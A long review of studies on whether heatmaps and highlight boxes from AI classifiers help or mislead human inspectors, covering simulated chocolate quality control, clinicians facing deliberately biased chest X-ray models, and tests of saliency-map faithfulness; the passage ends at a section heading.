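An AI system can be right that a product is faulty and still highlight the wrong part of it. The Siemens experiment used heatmaps from a working system, so its researchers could not control how often this happened. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) created such errors on purpose in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. Their two experiments at TU Dresden simulated quality control in a chocolate factory, and they chose for each image whether the AI's verdict was right and whether the highlight marked the right spot.

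### The simulated factory

Each experiment had 30 participants from the university's volunteer pool, with an average age of 25, who received course credit or €8 an hour. They looked at photographs of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars in three rows and decided whether the chocolate was faulty or intact. In a faulty mould, one bar had a small defect. Any deviation counted as a fault, so the hard part was finding the defect, not judging it.

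The first experiment used six kinds of defect, which differed greatly in difficulty. Participants made errors on 4% of the moulds with air bubbles and 45% of those with fractures. The second experiment therefore used only fractures, on a mould that the researchers had assembled from copies of a single bar to keep the lighting even.

Before each mould appeared, participants read a message for 1.5 seconds, either "Machine Learning: chocolate is faulty!" or "Machine Learning: chocolate is okay!". They then had up to five seconds to press a key. In one of the two blocks of trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The researchers wrote the verdicts and positioned the boxes themselves, without using AI, and did not tell participants how often either would be wrong.

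Each block had 90 moulds in the first experiment and 150 in the second, and two thirds of them were faulty. The table shows the average error rates and response times, first with the verdict alone and then with boxes.

| Situation | Share of moulds | Errors, experiment 1 | Errors, experiment 2 | Seconds, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, box on the fault | 46.7% | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% | 3.2 → 1.2 |
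| Right verdict, box in the wrong place | 10% | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% | 3.1 → 2.9 |
| False alarm, box on intact chocolate | 10% | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Missed fault, no box | 10% | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% | 3.2 → 3.0 |
| Intact mould, verdict "okay", no box | 23.3% | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.8% → 2.2% | 3.7 → 3.5 |

Only the changes in the first two rows of error rates are statistically significant. Across all moulds, boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second, and made participants faster in both. The verdict was right on 80% of the moulds, so a participant who accepted every verdict would have made 20% errors. In the second, harder experiment, participants made more errors than that with the verdict alone and fewer with boxes.

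The overall gain depends on how often the boxes are right. In the second experiment, correctly placed boxes helped the average participant catch about 22 more faults, while misplaced boxes caused about four extra misses. If participants had not changed their behaviour, the boxes would have done more harm than good only if they were misplaced on more than about 55% of the correctly flagged moulds. People would probably stop paying attention to the boxes well before that point.

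### What a box does to the search

An eye tracker recorded where participants looked, which shows how a box changed their search in each situation.

When the AI's verdict was right and the box was on the defect, participants looked at the box, saw the defect and answered. They looked at the defect in 93.9% of these trials in the second experiment, compared with 73.5% when they had to find it themselves, and they took less than half as long.

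When the verdict was right but the box was in the wrong place, participants looked at the box and found intact chocolate. Many then cut short their search of the other bars. Participants spent 1.6 seconds on the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and looked at the faulty spot in 53.6% of trials instead of 74.9%. That drop of 21 percentage points is close to the 25-point rise in errors, and in the first experiment both figures were about 10 points. Most of the extra errors probably came from participants who never looked at the fault rather than those who saw it and dismissed it. Response times alone would not have shown this, because the time spent looking at the misplaced box offset the time saved on searching.

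A false alarm looks the same to the inspector, who sees the verdict "faulty" and a box around intact chocolate. Participants again spent less time searching the rest of the mould, 2.1 seconds instead of 3.9. This time there was no fault to find, so they saved a second without making more errors. In these experiments, a box with no fault inside was equally likely to mean a false alarm or a fault elsewhere, so approving every such mould would have been right half the time.

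When the system missed a fault, participants saw the verdict "okay" and no box in either block. People who know the system can mark faults may take the absence of a box as proof that there are none. Participants did approve intact moulds slightly faster in the block with boxes, which Müller and colleagues tentatively attribute to such reassurance. But they searched moulds with missed faults just as thoroughly in both blocks, and the rise in errors from 43.1% without boxes to 50.9% with them could be due to chance. With only 30 participants, the experiment does not rule out a modest effect.

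### Rejecting a right verdict because of its explanation

The misplaced boxes caused errors of under-reliance rather than over-reliance. Participants who simply believed the message "chocolate is faulty!" would have answered correctly every time. Those who erred checked the highlighted area, found that it did not support the verdict, and wrongly overruled it.

Explanations are supposed to let people check the evidence behind a verdict. Participants did check it, but they drew the wrong conclusion. Müller and colleagues compare the task with a program that labels a photograph "dog" and highlights the grass. Nobody would conclude that the animal is not a dog, because a viewer can see at a glance that it is one. An inspector who sees a highlighted box with no defect in it, however, has to search up to 80 other bars. Participants may not have known that a correct verdict can come with a wrong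 explanation, or they may have known but decided that the search was not worth the effort. The experiments cannot show which, although the first problem calls for better training and the second for a different display.

A box can also be in the wrong place for different reasons. The classifier may have detected the fault while the highlighting method marked another bar, in which case the explanation is unfaithful but the verdict is still good evidence of a fault. Or the classifier may have reacted to a harmless reflection and been right by luck, so that the box is faithful but the verdict is almost worthless as evidence. An inspector cannot tell these cases apart on the screen, but the right response to both is to keep searching.

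When the highlights were boxes, participants missed about as many faults after a correct warning with a misplaced box (54.1%) as after an incorrect "okay" verdict (50.9%), so the misplaced box cancelled the benefit of the warning. Müller and colleagues conclude that a poor highlight can sometimes be worse than none, especially when the verdict is likely to be right.

The effect varied among participants. Some barely searched after finding an empty box, some searched at length, and most were somewhere in between.

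### Misplaced highlights outside the laboratory

Real systems do highlight the wrong areas, although it is hard to know how often. DTU Compute's *How can you trust an AI model if you do not understand* (2025) describes a doctoral project on grain inspection at the Technical University of Denmark. The heatmaps often marked both correct and incorrect areas, and the models often focused on shadows or background variations. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, most papers on industrial inspection present heatmaps that appear to mark the right region without checking whether the marked pixels influenced the model's decision. A manufacturer that buys such a system may therefore have no figure for how often its highlights are wrong.

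Real heatmaps are also less tidy than a red box. Müller and colleagues chose boxes partly because a box does not cover the fault. They also cite 1993 research on marked tumours in chest X-rays, in which closed circles helped readers find tumours inside the mark more than broken circles did, but also made them miss more tumours outside it. A blurred heatmap might therefore help less than a box and distract less when it is wrong, but the chocolate experiments did not compare the two.

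Some quality decisions have no clear right answer, such as whether a chocolate bar with a visible flaw is still good enough to sell. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller tested whether heatmaps change such judgements. The heatmaps had no overall effect, but participants discarded more chocolate when the fault was large but inconspicuous, and less when it was small but conspicuous. Both shifts appeared only when participants relied on the heatmap without looking at the original image. This evidence is weaker than that from the two full experiments because it comes from a conference abstract that gives no sample size.

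### How much explanation a production line has time for

A box takes almost no time to read. Researchers studying production lines have recently considered longer explanations, but have very rarely tested these on the people who would use them.

Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, tested only three people, all experienced press operators at a car manufacturer. They responded to simulated machine faults, once with bare warnings and error codes and once with causes, confidence cues and recommended actions added. Apak reports that the fuller display led to steadier trust and less effort interpreting warnings. The paper measured response time and accuracy but gives no figures for either. The operators faced the same four faults under both displays, so practice may explain part of any difference. The warnings came from sensors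 rather than images.

For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers at the chip manufacturer Infineon for about 15 minutes each. They recorded what the engineers said they wanted and did not measure their performance. The two engineers who ran daily production wanted to know what was wrong and where to look, whether values were within their limits, and when the system needed checking again, but did not ask how the model worked. The two who developed new processes wanted an explanation of the model, along with confidence scores. None of the four used AI in routine production work, and the system they discussed predicts quality from sensor data. Their answers still suggest that the right amount of detail depends on the job, and that someone who has to act immediately mainly wants to know where to look.

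Two other papers only propose designs. In *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection*, Aharari (2026) proposes adjusting the explanation to the system's confidence and the cost of an error. Above about 0.90 confidence, the operator would see only the verdict and a few basic figures. Between 0.60 and 0.90, the display would add faint highlights, and below 0.60 it would show measurements, locations and notes on uncertainty. For high-risk products, that full display would appear at any confidence up to 0.90. Aharari built prototype screens for trays of frozen seafood and for packaged food on a conveyor belt, but has only described how to evaluate them.

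The proposal would keep routine screens uncluttered, but confident verdicts can be wrong, and operators would see the least evidence for these verdicts, even with high-risk products, unless they asked for more. In the chocolate experiments, boxes also prevented most errors on moulds where the verdict was right. If a good system is usually confident when it is right, Aharari's rule would often hide highlights where they help most.

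Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) also present an untested design in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*. It draws on two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers. They warn of "explanation fatigue" and want displays to adapt to the user and leave out explanations that have become redundant.

Studies outside factories give some reason for caution about long and adaptive explanations. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small devices. Every kind of explanation slowed people down, but structured ones did so less than unstructured ones. Users were less satisfied with the recommendations when structured explanations appeared adaptively than when they were always visible. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied software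 that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings, and found that work with explanations took about twice as long on average as work without them. One participant still felt much faster with explanations, and in one part of the study was, because "you can rely very much on the AI having marked everything important". The same habit made people miss faults in the chocolate moulds. A factory that wants to know whether explanations save time should measure how long the work takes rather than ask workers whether they feel faster.

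### What an inspector needs, and how far the students can stand in

An inspector with a few seconds per item needs to be able to check a highlight by looking, as the Siemens workers could with a reference picture beside the board. The inspector also needs a rule for when the highlighted area shows no fault. The chocolate experiments support searching the rest of the product before overruling the warning, though Müller and colleagues did not test whether such an instruction would work. The search would take time on every false alarm, so a factory should also find out how often the fault is outside the highlighted area. When the AI misses a fault, there is no highlight to check, and only a separate search can catch it. Müller and colleagues question whether that search is worthwhile for one chocolate bar in several hundred, but it may be for a part whose failure could injure someone.

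The participants were students, and some inspected poorly. The researchers replaced four people in the second experiment because one had judged the AI instead of the chocolate, one had fallen asleep and two could not see the faults. But the task needed little expertise, and marks probably direct other people's attention in the same way. Müller and colleagues cite similar harmful effects of misplaced marks in mammography, surgery and luggage screening. The effect probably goes in the same direction for trained inspectors.

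The boxes may have a smaller effect on trained inspectors, who find more faults unaided. Both the benefit and the harm from the boxes were larger when faults were harder to find, which suggests that training would shrink both. In earlier research on mammography, however, marks helped weaker readers and made the strongest ones worse.

The experiment also differed from factory work in that the students worked for about an hour, with no real products at stake, and two thirds of their moulds were faulty. On most production lines faults are rare, so when the highlighted area shows no fault, it will usually be a false alarm and the inspector will usually be right to stop searching. Months of such experience could make the habit of stopping there stronger than it was in the laboratory, but no experiment here lasted long enough to test this.

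## Hospital clinicians and a biased model: can a heatmap expose the fault?

The students in the chocolate experiments overruled correct warnings because the highlighted area showed no fault. The same habit could be useful in a hospital. If a heatmap shows that a model based its diagnosis from a chest X-ray on something outside the lungs, a clinician has good reason to disregard it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians would do so in a randomised study published in JAMA in December 2023. They gave clinicians deliberately faulty models, with heatmaps that marked irrelevant parts of the image.

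### Models with planted faults

The cases described patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe difficulty breathing. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have several of them or none.

The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read nine cases online, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and assessed all three diseases in every case. The first two cases came without AI, the next six with AI scores, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The study randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the scores alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps.

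Three of the six AI cases used a standard model, and the other three used a model with a fault in its score for one disease. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists three such faults. One model gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over, and the third gave a high COPD score to every X-ray processed with a particular image filter. Each clinician saw only one of these faults, and the scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model. BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, another copy of the registration, adds that scores ran from 0 to 100 and that a Grad-CAM heatmap appeared only for scores above 50.

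Without AI, clinicians got 73% of their assessments right. The table shows their accuracy with each model and the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the loss. Healthcare Dive reports that this recovery, 2.3 points, was not statistically significant. The clinicians made about 4,100 assessments with biased models. If these were independent, the margin of error would be about three points either way, but it is wider because each clinician made nine of them. The study therefore does not rule out a modest benefit from the heatmaps. By the same rough calculation, the extra 1.5 points from heatmaps with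 the standard model could also be due to chance.

Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. The design made this likely because each planted fault could only raise a score. Every clinician saw the unaided cases first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the changes from baseline. This does not affect the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps, because both groups followed the same order.

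### Why the misplaced heatmaps did not help

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious, with heatmaps that highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease. The researchers expected clinicians to notice the faults and stop relying on the scores.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how one of these heatmaps was produced. The team trained a model to predict age and presented its output to clinicians as a pneumonia score. On the X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, the heatmap marked features outside the lungs, such as bone density, which is a clue to age. The heatmap reflected reasonably faithfully how the model produced the score, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia even though the score was useless for detecting it.

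To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to notice that the colour lies on bone, know that coloured regions drove the score, and conclude that the score reveals little about the lungs. According to Jabbour, clinicians must understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates. The map doesn't indicate age, so a reader who doesn't know that a network can estimate age from bones may mistake the colour's position for imprecision, especially since Grad-CAM maps are always coarse.

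The rest of the case may also have made the score seem reasonable. An 80-year-old who struggles to breathe may well have pneumonia, and the history and laboratory results give other reasons to think so. Clinicians have no quick way to check the cause of respiratory failure, whereas the chocolate inspectors could look inside a box for a fault in a second. This is partly why unaided clinicians were right in only 73% of their assessments. A clinician who realizes from the heatmap that the score is worthless still doesn't know that the patient is free of the disease, so at best their accuracy returns to that 73%.

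The participants were younger than the average clinician, took part through a web survey and did not read X-rays for a living. Specialists might have understood the maps better, but the radiologists in the Senoner experiment also accepted most of their system's false alarms when they saw heatmaps.

### Shortcuts that a heatmap reveals or hides

The Michigan team planted its faults, but models often learn similar ones on their own. A well-documented example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a drain, a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain, and a network can score well by detecting the tube. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) summarises a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a network trained on a large public collection from the US National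 Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. It therefore did worse on patients without drains, who are the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

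Some shortcuts are easy to see on a heatmap. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes how a classifier can learn to use the hospital code stamped in the corner of an X-ray, and cites earlier studies that documented such failures in detecting pneumonia and COVID-19. If one hospital treats sicker patients, its code predicts disease. A heatmap that highlighted the corner would reveal this shortcut immediately, because that part of the image shows no disease.

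A drain, on the other hand, lies in the chest, often close to the collapsed lung, so a heatmap that highlights it can look correct even though the network is using the wrong evidence. The cells of a Grad-CAM map are much wider than the tube, so the reader cannot tell whether the network detected the drain or the edge of the lung.

A third kind of cue has no particular location. The filter in the Michigan COPD model altered the whole image, as would a difference between scanners. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews studies in which networks used signs of a patient's sex, age or race that people cannot see in the image. If such signs are spread through the lungs, the heatmap will highlight the lungs, as a clinician would expect.

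*RoentMod* (2025) notes that heatmaps have nevertheless helped developers find visible shortcuts, but that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand to do so. A clinician, by contrast, sees only one patient's map.

### Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by comparing heatmaps from before and after the replacement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that some methods were insensitive to the weights or to the labels used in training. RoentMod suggests that a map might stay the same because it follows patterns in the image, such as edges, that are there whatever the network has learned. An outline of the ribs and heart looks meaningful on an X-ray even if it has nothing to do with the network's decision.

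A heatmap that fails this test is not credible, but one that passes may still explain a particular decision poorly, because the test only checks whether the map depends on the network.

A second approach compares heatmaps with experts' outlines of the disease. Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that heatmaps located abnormalities on chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists did. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports a similar gap on 520 findings that radiologists had also marked. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type that processes an image as patches. Radiologists asked to mark one representative point hit the outline 88.8% of the time. Larger networks do not reliably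 close such gaps, as the title of *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) indicates.

As with a misplaced box on a chocolate mould, however, a heatmap that misses the expert's outline does not show whether the map or the network was at fault. The Michigan heatmaps would have failed this test because they were faithful to a bad model. A map can also pass the test without being fully faithful. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out that a classifier may use evidence both inside and outside a lesion, so a map concentrated on the lesion may leave out part of what mattered. Its example is a public set of brain scans in which earlier researchers could predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. Agreement with an expert's outline measures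 plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

The most direct test is to change the image and see how the network's score changes. If a region mattered, covering it should lower the score. Choosing a cover is difficult, because a grey square makes the X-ray unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the square itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes newer methods that try to keep the altered image realistic. An earlier test involved removing the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest and retraining the network without them. In that test, several heatmap methods did little better than a random ranking.

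In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) combined experts' outlines with tests that covered parts of the image. They mainly studied medical vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. They covered each of 256 patches of an X-ray in turn and recorded how much the model's answer shifted. They then compared these shifts with heatmaps of the model's "attention", the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. For the three versions of Google's MedGemma model, the correlation between a patch's attention and its effect on the answer was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17, so patches with more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less.

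Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but 99.1% of its answers stayed the same when it received only the text of the question. It barely used the image, so a heatmap had almost nothing to explain. Two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays did better. Their Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' outlines more closely than shuffled maps did on every measure. In one of them, the hottest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 percentage points more often than with shuffled maps. The difference is real, but it gives a clinician only weak evidence about a single patient.

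Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, offer one reason why heatmaps of vision-language models can look convincing when they are wrong. Asked to explain "cat", a heatmap may light up the dog in a photograph that contains no cat. These models represent each word as a direction in a space with many dimensions, and related words point in similar directions. If $\theta$ is the angle between the directions for "dog" and "cat", and the heatmap method treats the word's direction linearly, then

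$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos(\theta)\, V_{\text{dog}} + \text{remainder}$$

where $V$ is the map for each word. The map for "cat" contains a faded copy of the map for "dog". Among all pairs of 1,000 common image labels, $\cos(\theta)$ averaged 0.59 and was never zero, so such copies are the rule. Bilgiç and colleagues propose removing the shared part before computing the map. Their examples are everyday photographs, but two lung diseases may be at least as closely related as a dog and a cat.

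### Heatmaps as a warning of error

A supervisor mainly wants to know whether a particular verdict is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could reveal wrong verdicts at a hospital that had not supplied the training data. They trained two networks on the NIH collection and tested them on further NIH images, on X-rays from Stanford Hospital in California and on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a given finding was present. Depending on the network and site, 47% to 66% of the reported findings were false alarms.

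They scored each heatmap by "enrichment", the share of its heat inside the chest region divided by the share of the image that this region covers. A map with evenly spread heat scores 1, and one concentrated on the lungs and heart scores higher. If implausible maps revealed errors, wrong reports should have scored lower than right ones. For the convolutional network, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong reports at every site, and fewer than 3% of reports scored below 1. Maps as obviously misplaced as those in the Michigan study were rare, and the maps for most false alarms showed heat in the chest.

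The researchers used AUROC again, here meaning the chance that a correct report scores higher than a false alarm. On the NIH images, enrichment scored 0.484, slightly worse than guessing, while the margin, the distance between the network's score and the cut-off for reporting a finding, scored 0.646. In Hanoi enrichment did better, at 0.618, but the margin was still higher, at 0.685. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector calibrated on NIH data changed little, and the confidence intervals ruled out a gain above 0.011 at any site.

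For the convolutional network, it even made the detector worse in Hanoi. On the NIH images, once the detector had taken confidence into account, verdicts with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, but in Hanoi they were more often right. A clinician who had learned to read the maps at one hospital could therefore misread them at another.

These heatmaps passed the weight-scrambling test. After the researchers scrambled the last part of the convolutional network, the correlation between the old and new maps was only 0.03. The maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned, but that did not make them useful for catching errors.

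Part of the reason is mathematical. In many convolutional networks, including the one in this study, the last step averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights. For such a network, the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU add up to the raw score itself, apart from a constant $b^c$:

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij} = y^c - b^c$$

The heatmap divides the model's score among the cells of a grid. A high score must produce heat somewhere, whether the verdict is right or wrong, so the heat does not independently confirm the verdict. The map adds only the heat's location to what the supervisor already knows from the score.

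Chapagai and colleagues did not test clinicians. Their enrichment score measures whether the heat lies in the chest, but a radiologist could notice subtler problems, such as heat over the heart in a case of suspected collapsed lung. The study also compared Grad-CAM with LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate the importance of image regions in different ways. For the convolutional network, enrichment scores from Grad-CAM and SHAP correlated well (0.66 to 0.79), but those from LIME correlated poorly with both (0.06 to 0.45). A supervisor who sees only one map would not know that another method might have marked a different area.

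### When plausibility governs belief

People do react to implausible explanations when they can recognise them. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) asked 60 students to review 40 photographs that a simulated program had labelled "cat" or "dog". The program was right on 95% of the images for some students and 70% for others. One group saw no explanation, another saw hand-drawn boxes on distinctive features such as eyes, ears and paws, and a third saw boxes on the background or on nondescript patches of fur. The researchers had first checked with 14 other people that the two sets of boxes differed in how meaningful they seemed.

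Students then looked at 50 new photographs without labels or boxes, predicted whether the program would get each one right, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly fewer correct answers than either of the other groups. Their percentage estimates were also lower, but the difference was significant only when compared with students who had seen no explanation. Meaningful boxes did not raise the estimates above those of the group without explanations.

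Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students could see how often the program was right, yet the boxes still changed their opinion of it. Nourani and colleagues conclude that understanding a program's logic may matter more for trust than its observed record. The students' caution may have been sensible, although the paper describes their lower estimates as a misjudgement. A program that identifies cats by the grass behind them may well fail on new photographs, just as the pneumothorax network did on X-rays without drains. But a box on the grass is a useful warning only if the program really relied on the grass; otherwise it creates needless distrust.

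Nourani and colleagues also distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. The students in their study could judge only plausibility, and the same is true of most supervisors. A clinician would keep trusting a bad model if an unfaithful heatmap highlighted the right organ, and could reject a good model if a faithful heatmap highlighted a valid but unfamiliar cue.

A heatmap's appearance can also affect trust. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks to resist small malicious changes to images and smoothed their internal feature maps, which made the heatmaps sparser and more stable. In a study, 65 participants rated the smoothed maps as more trustworthy, and the change did not reduce faithfulness by the researchers' measure. But on one of the three image sets, the smoothed network labelled only 66.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with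 96.3% for a conventionally trained network. The extra resistance to attack may justify that loss of accuracy in some uses, but the loss is not visible in the cleaner heatmap.

### Explanation or validation

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer "false hope" to clinicians. A heatmap leaves its viewer to guess why the highlighted area mattered, a problem they called the interpretability gap. People tend to assume the model's reason was the one they would have had, so they take a highlighted patch over the lung as a sign that the model has detected pneumonia. The explanation may also be wrong, and nothing on the screen shows when it is. They concluded that such methods can help developers examine a model as a whole but cannot reassure anyone about a single patient. They argued that hospitals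 should instead rely on thorough validation, which means testing the model's accuracy on many patients, including some from other hospitals.

The later experiments support the negative half of this argument. Faults meant to be obvious misled the Michigan clinicians, and heatmaps in the Chapagai study barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, cites an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM highly for clarity and trust, which is consistent with false reassurance.

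The radiologists in the Senoner experiment accepted more correct verdicts with heatmaps than without, so a heatmap can be useful even if it fails to expose errors. Developers have also used heatmaps to discover shortcuts, which is another reason to keep them. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept both points, because they object to using an explanation as proof that one particular verdict is sound.

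According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration has called for developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning. The Michigan results are evidence against treating a clinician's review of a heatmap as a safety check, though they do not make transparency pointless.

The Chapagai study also illustrates the weaknesses of validation. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked patients with edema, or fluid in the lungs, above others quite well. But with the cut-off chosen on NIH data, the share of edema cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. A hospital therefore has to validate the model on site before using it, and test the cut-off as well as the ranking. Even then, validation measures average performance over many patients, so a clinician who knows that a model is right 90% of the time still doesn't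 know whether it is right about a particular patient.

One proposal is to withhold doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and 45 patients with respiratory failure. On decisions where the AI prediction was wrong, or where the system would have withheld it by mistake, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% when they saw the bad predictions. When the screen showed instead that the model deferred to them, they recovered part of the lost accuracy.

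The clinicians also left more patients without the treatment they needed than when working without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. All of them had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not mean the disease was absent, but some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as a factory inspector might be reassured by the absence of a box. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in this condition. The researchers also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which no hospital could do. A working system would have to rely on something like the confidence margin, and would let many wrong predictions through.

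## Chest X-rays and scans: a marked region compared with example cases

Most of the experiments so far compared an explanation with no explanation, but a hospital also has to choose between kinds of explanation. A system that diagnoses pneumonia could draw a box around the suspicious part of the lung, or it could show the doctor a typical case of pneumonia for comparison. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues tested these two options with 220 US physicians in 2022 and published their study in *Radiology* in 2024.

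### A box or a typical case

The physicians were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays online, with a short clinical history. They looked at the X-ray first and then saw advice from "ChestAId", supposedly an AI tool about as good as an expert. The tool didn't exist, and radiologists had prepared the advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Each piece of advice came with a random confidence score between 65% and 94%. Physicians could accept, edit or reject the advice before giving their final diagnosis.

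One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a second X-ray, a typical example of the diagnosis, with a note that the tool had found the two images similar. Prinster and colleagues call the boxes a local explanation, because they concern only the image being diagnosed, and the typical example a global one, because it shows what the tool looks for in general.

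| | Marked region | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes led to significantly more correct diagnoses when the advice was right, and physicians spent about a sixth less time on it. When the advice was wrong, both groups did badly, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

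About half of the benefit came from two of the eight X-rays. When the advice was right, 97% of physicians who saw a box identified a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), compared with 80% of those who saw a typical case. For a rib fracture, the figures were 64% and 46%. Without these two X-rays, the gap shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 3.7. Physicians who concentrate on the lungs can overlook both conditions, and a box shows them where to look on the patient's own X-ray, which a typical case does not.

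The Prinster study found that boxes worked better than typical cases, but it had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether either worked better than advice alone. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians in a 2026 experiment did best when they saw only the prediction. The Prinster study also had no group that diagnosed the X-rays without AI. About three quarters of the diagnoses that followed wrong advice were wrong, but some physicians would have missed those conditions anyway.

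### Why quicker agreement can help and harm

Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", which combines how closely a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice and how quickly the physician reached it. Quick agreement gives a high positive score, quick disagreement gives a strongly negative one, and long deliberation gives a score near zero. Physicians who saw boxes scored higher, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as "reliance without verification" and warn that boxes may make people accept wrong advice too readily.

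That interpretation goes a little further than the data, because a physician could score higher either by skipping the check or by having an easier one to do. A box on an X-ray takes less time to read than a second X-ray. If two physicians check the advice equally carefully and both accept it, the one with the box will finish sooner and receive a higher score. The difference in reading time would also explain how the score could rise for wrong advice while accuracy hardly changed.

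Accepting advice more readily is still dangerous when the advice is wrong. Suppose an explanation makes physicians 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice. If the advice is right on 75 of 100 X-rays, they gain 7.5 correct diagnoses. On the other 25 they lose at most 2.5, because some physicians who reject wrong advice settle on a different wrong diagnosis. The net effect depends on how often the system errs where the hospital uses it. With networks that raise as many false alarms as those in the Chapagai study, quick agreement would do more harm than good.

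For the wrong advice in the Prinster study, I roughly calculate a margin of error of about eight points either way, so boxes could have lowered accuracy there by up to 11 points or raised it by about six. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they felt. The RSNA quotes Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, warning radiologists not to rely too much on the computer and to keep their own training in mind.

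### Examples that teach where a system draws the line

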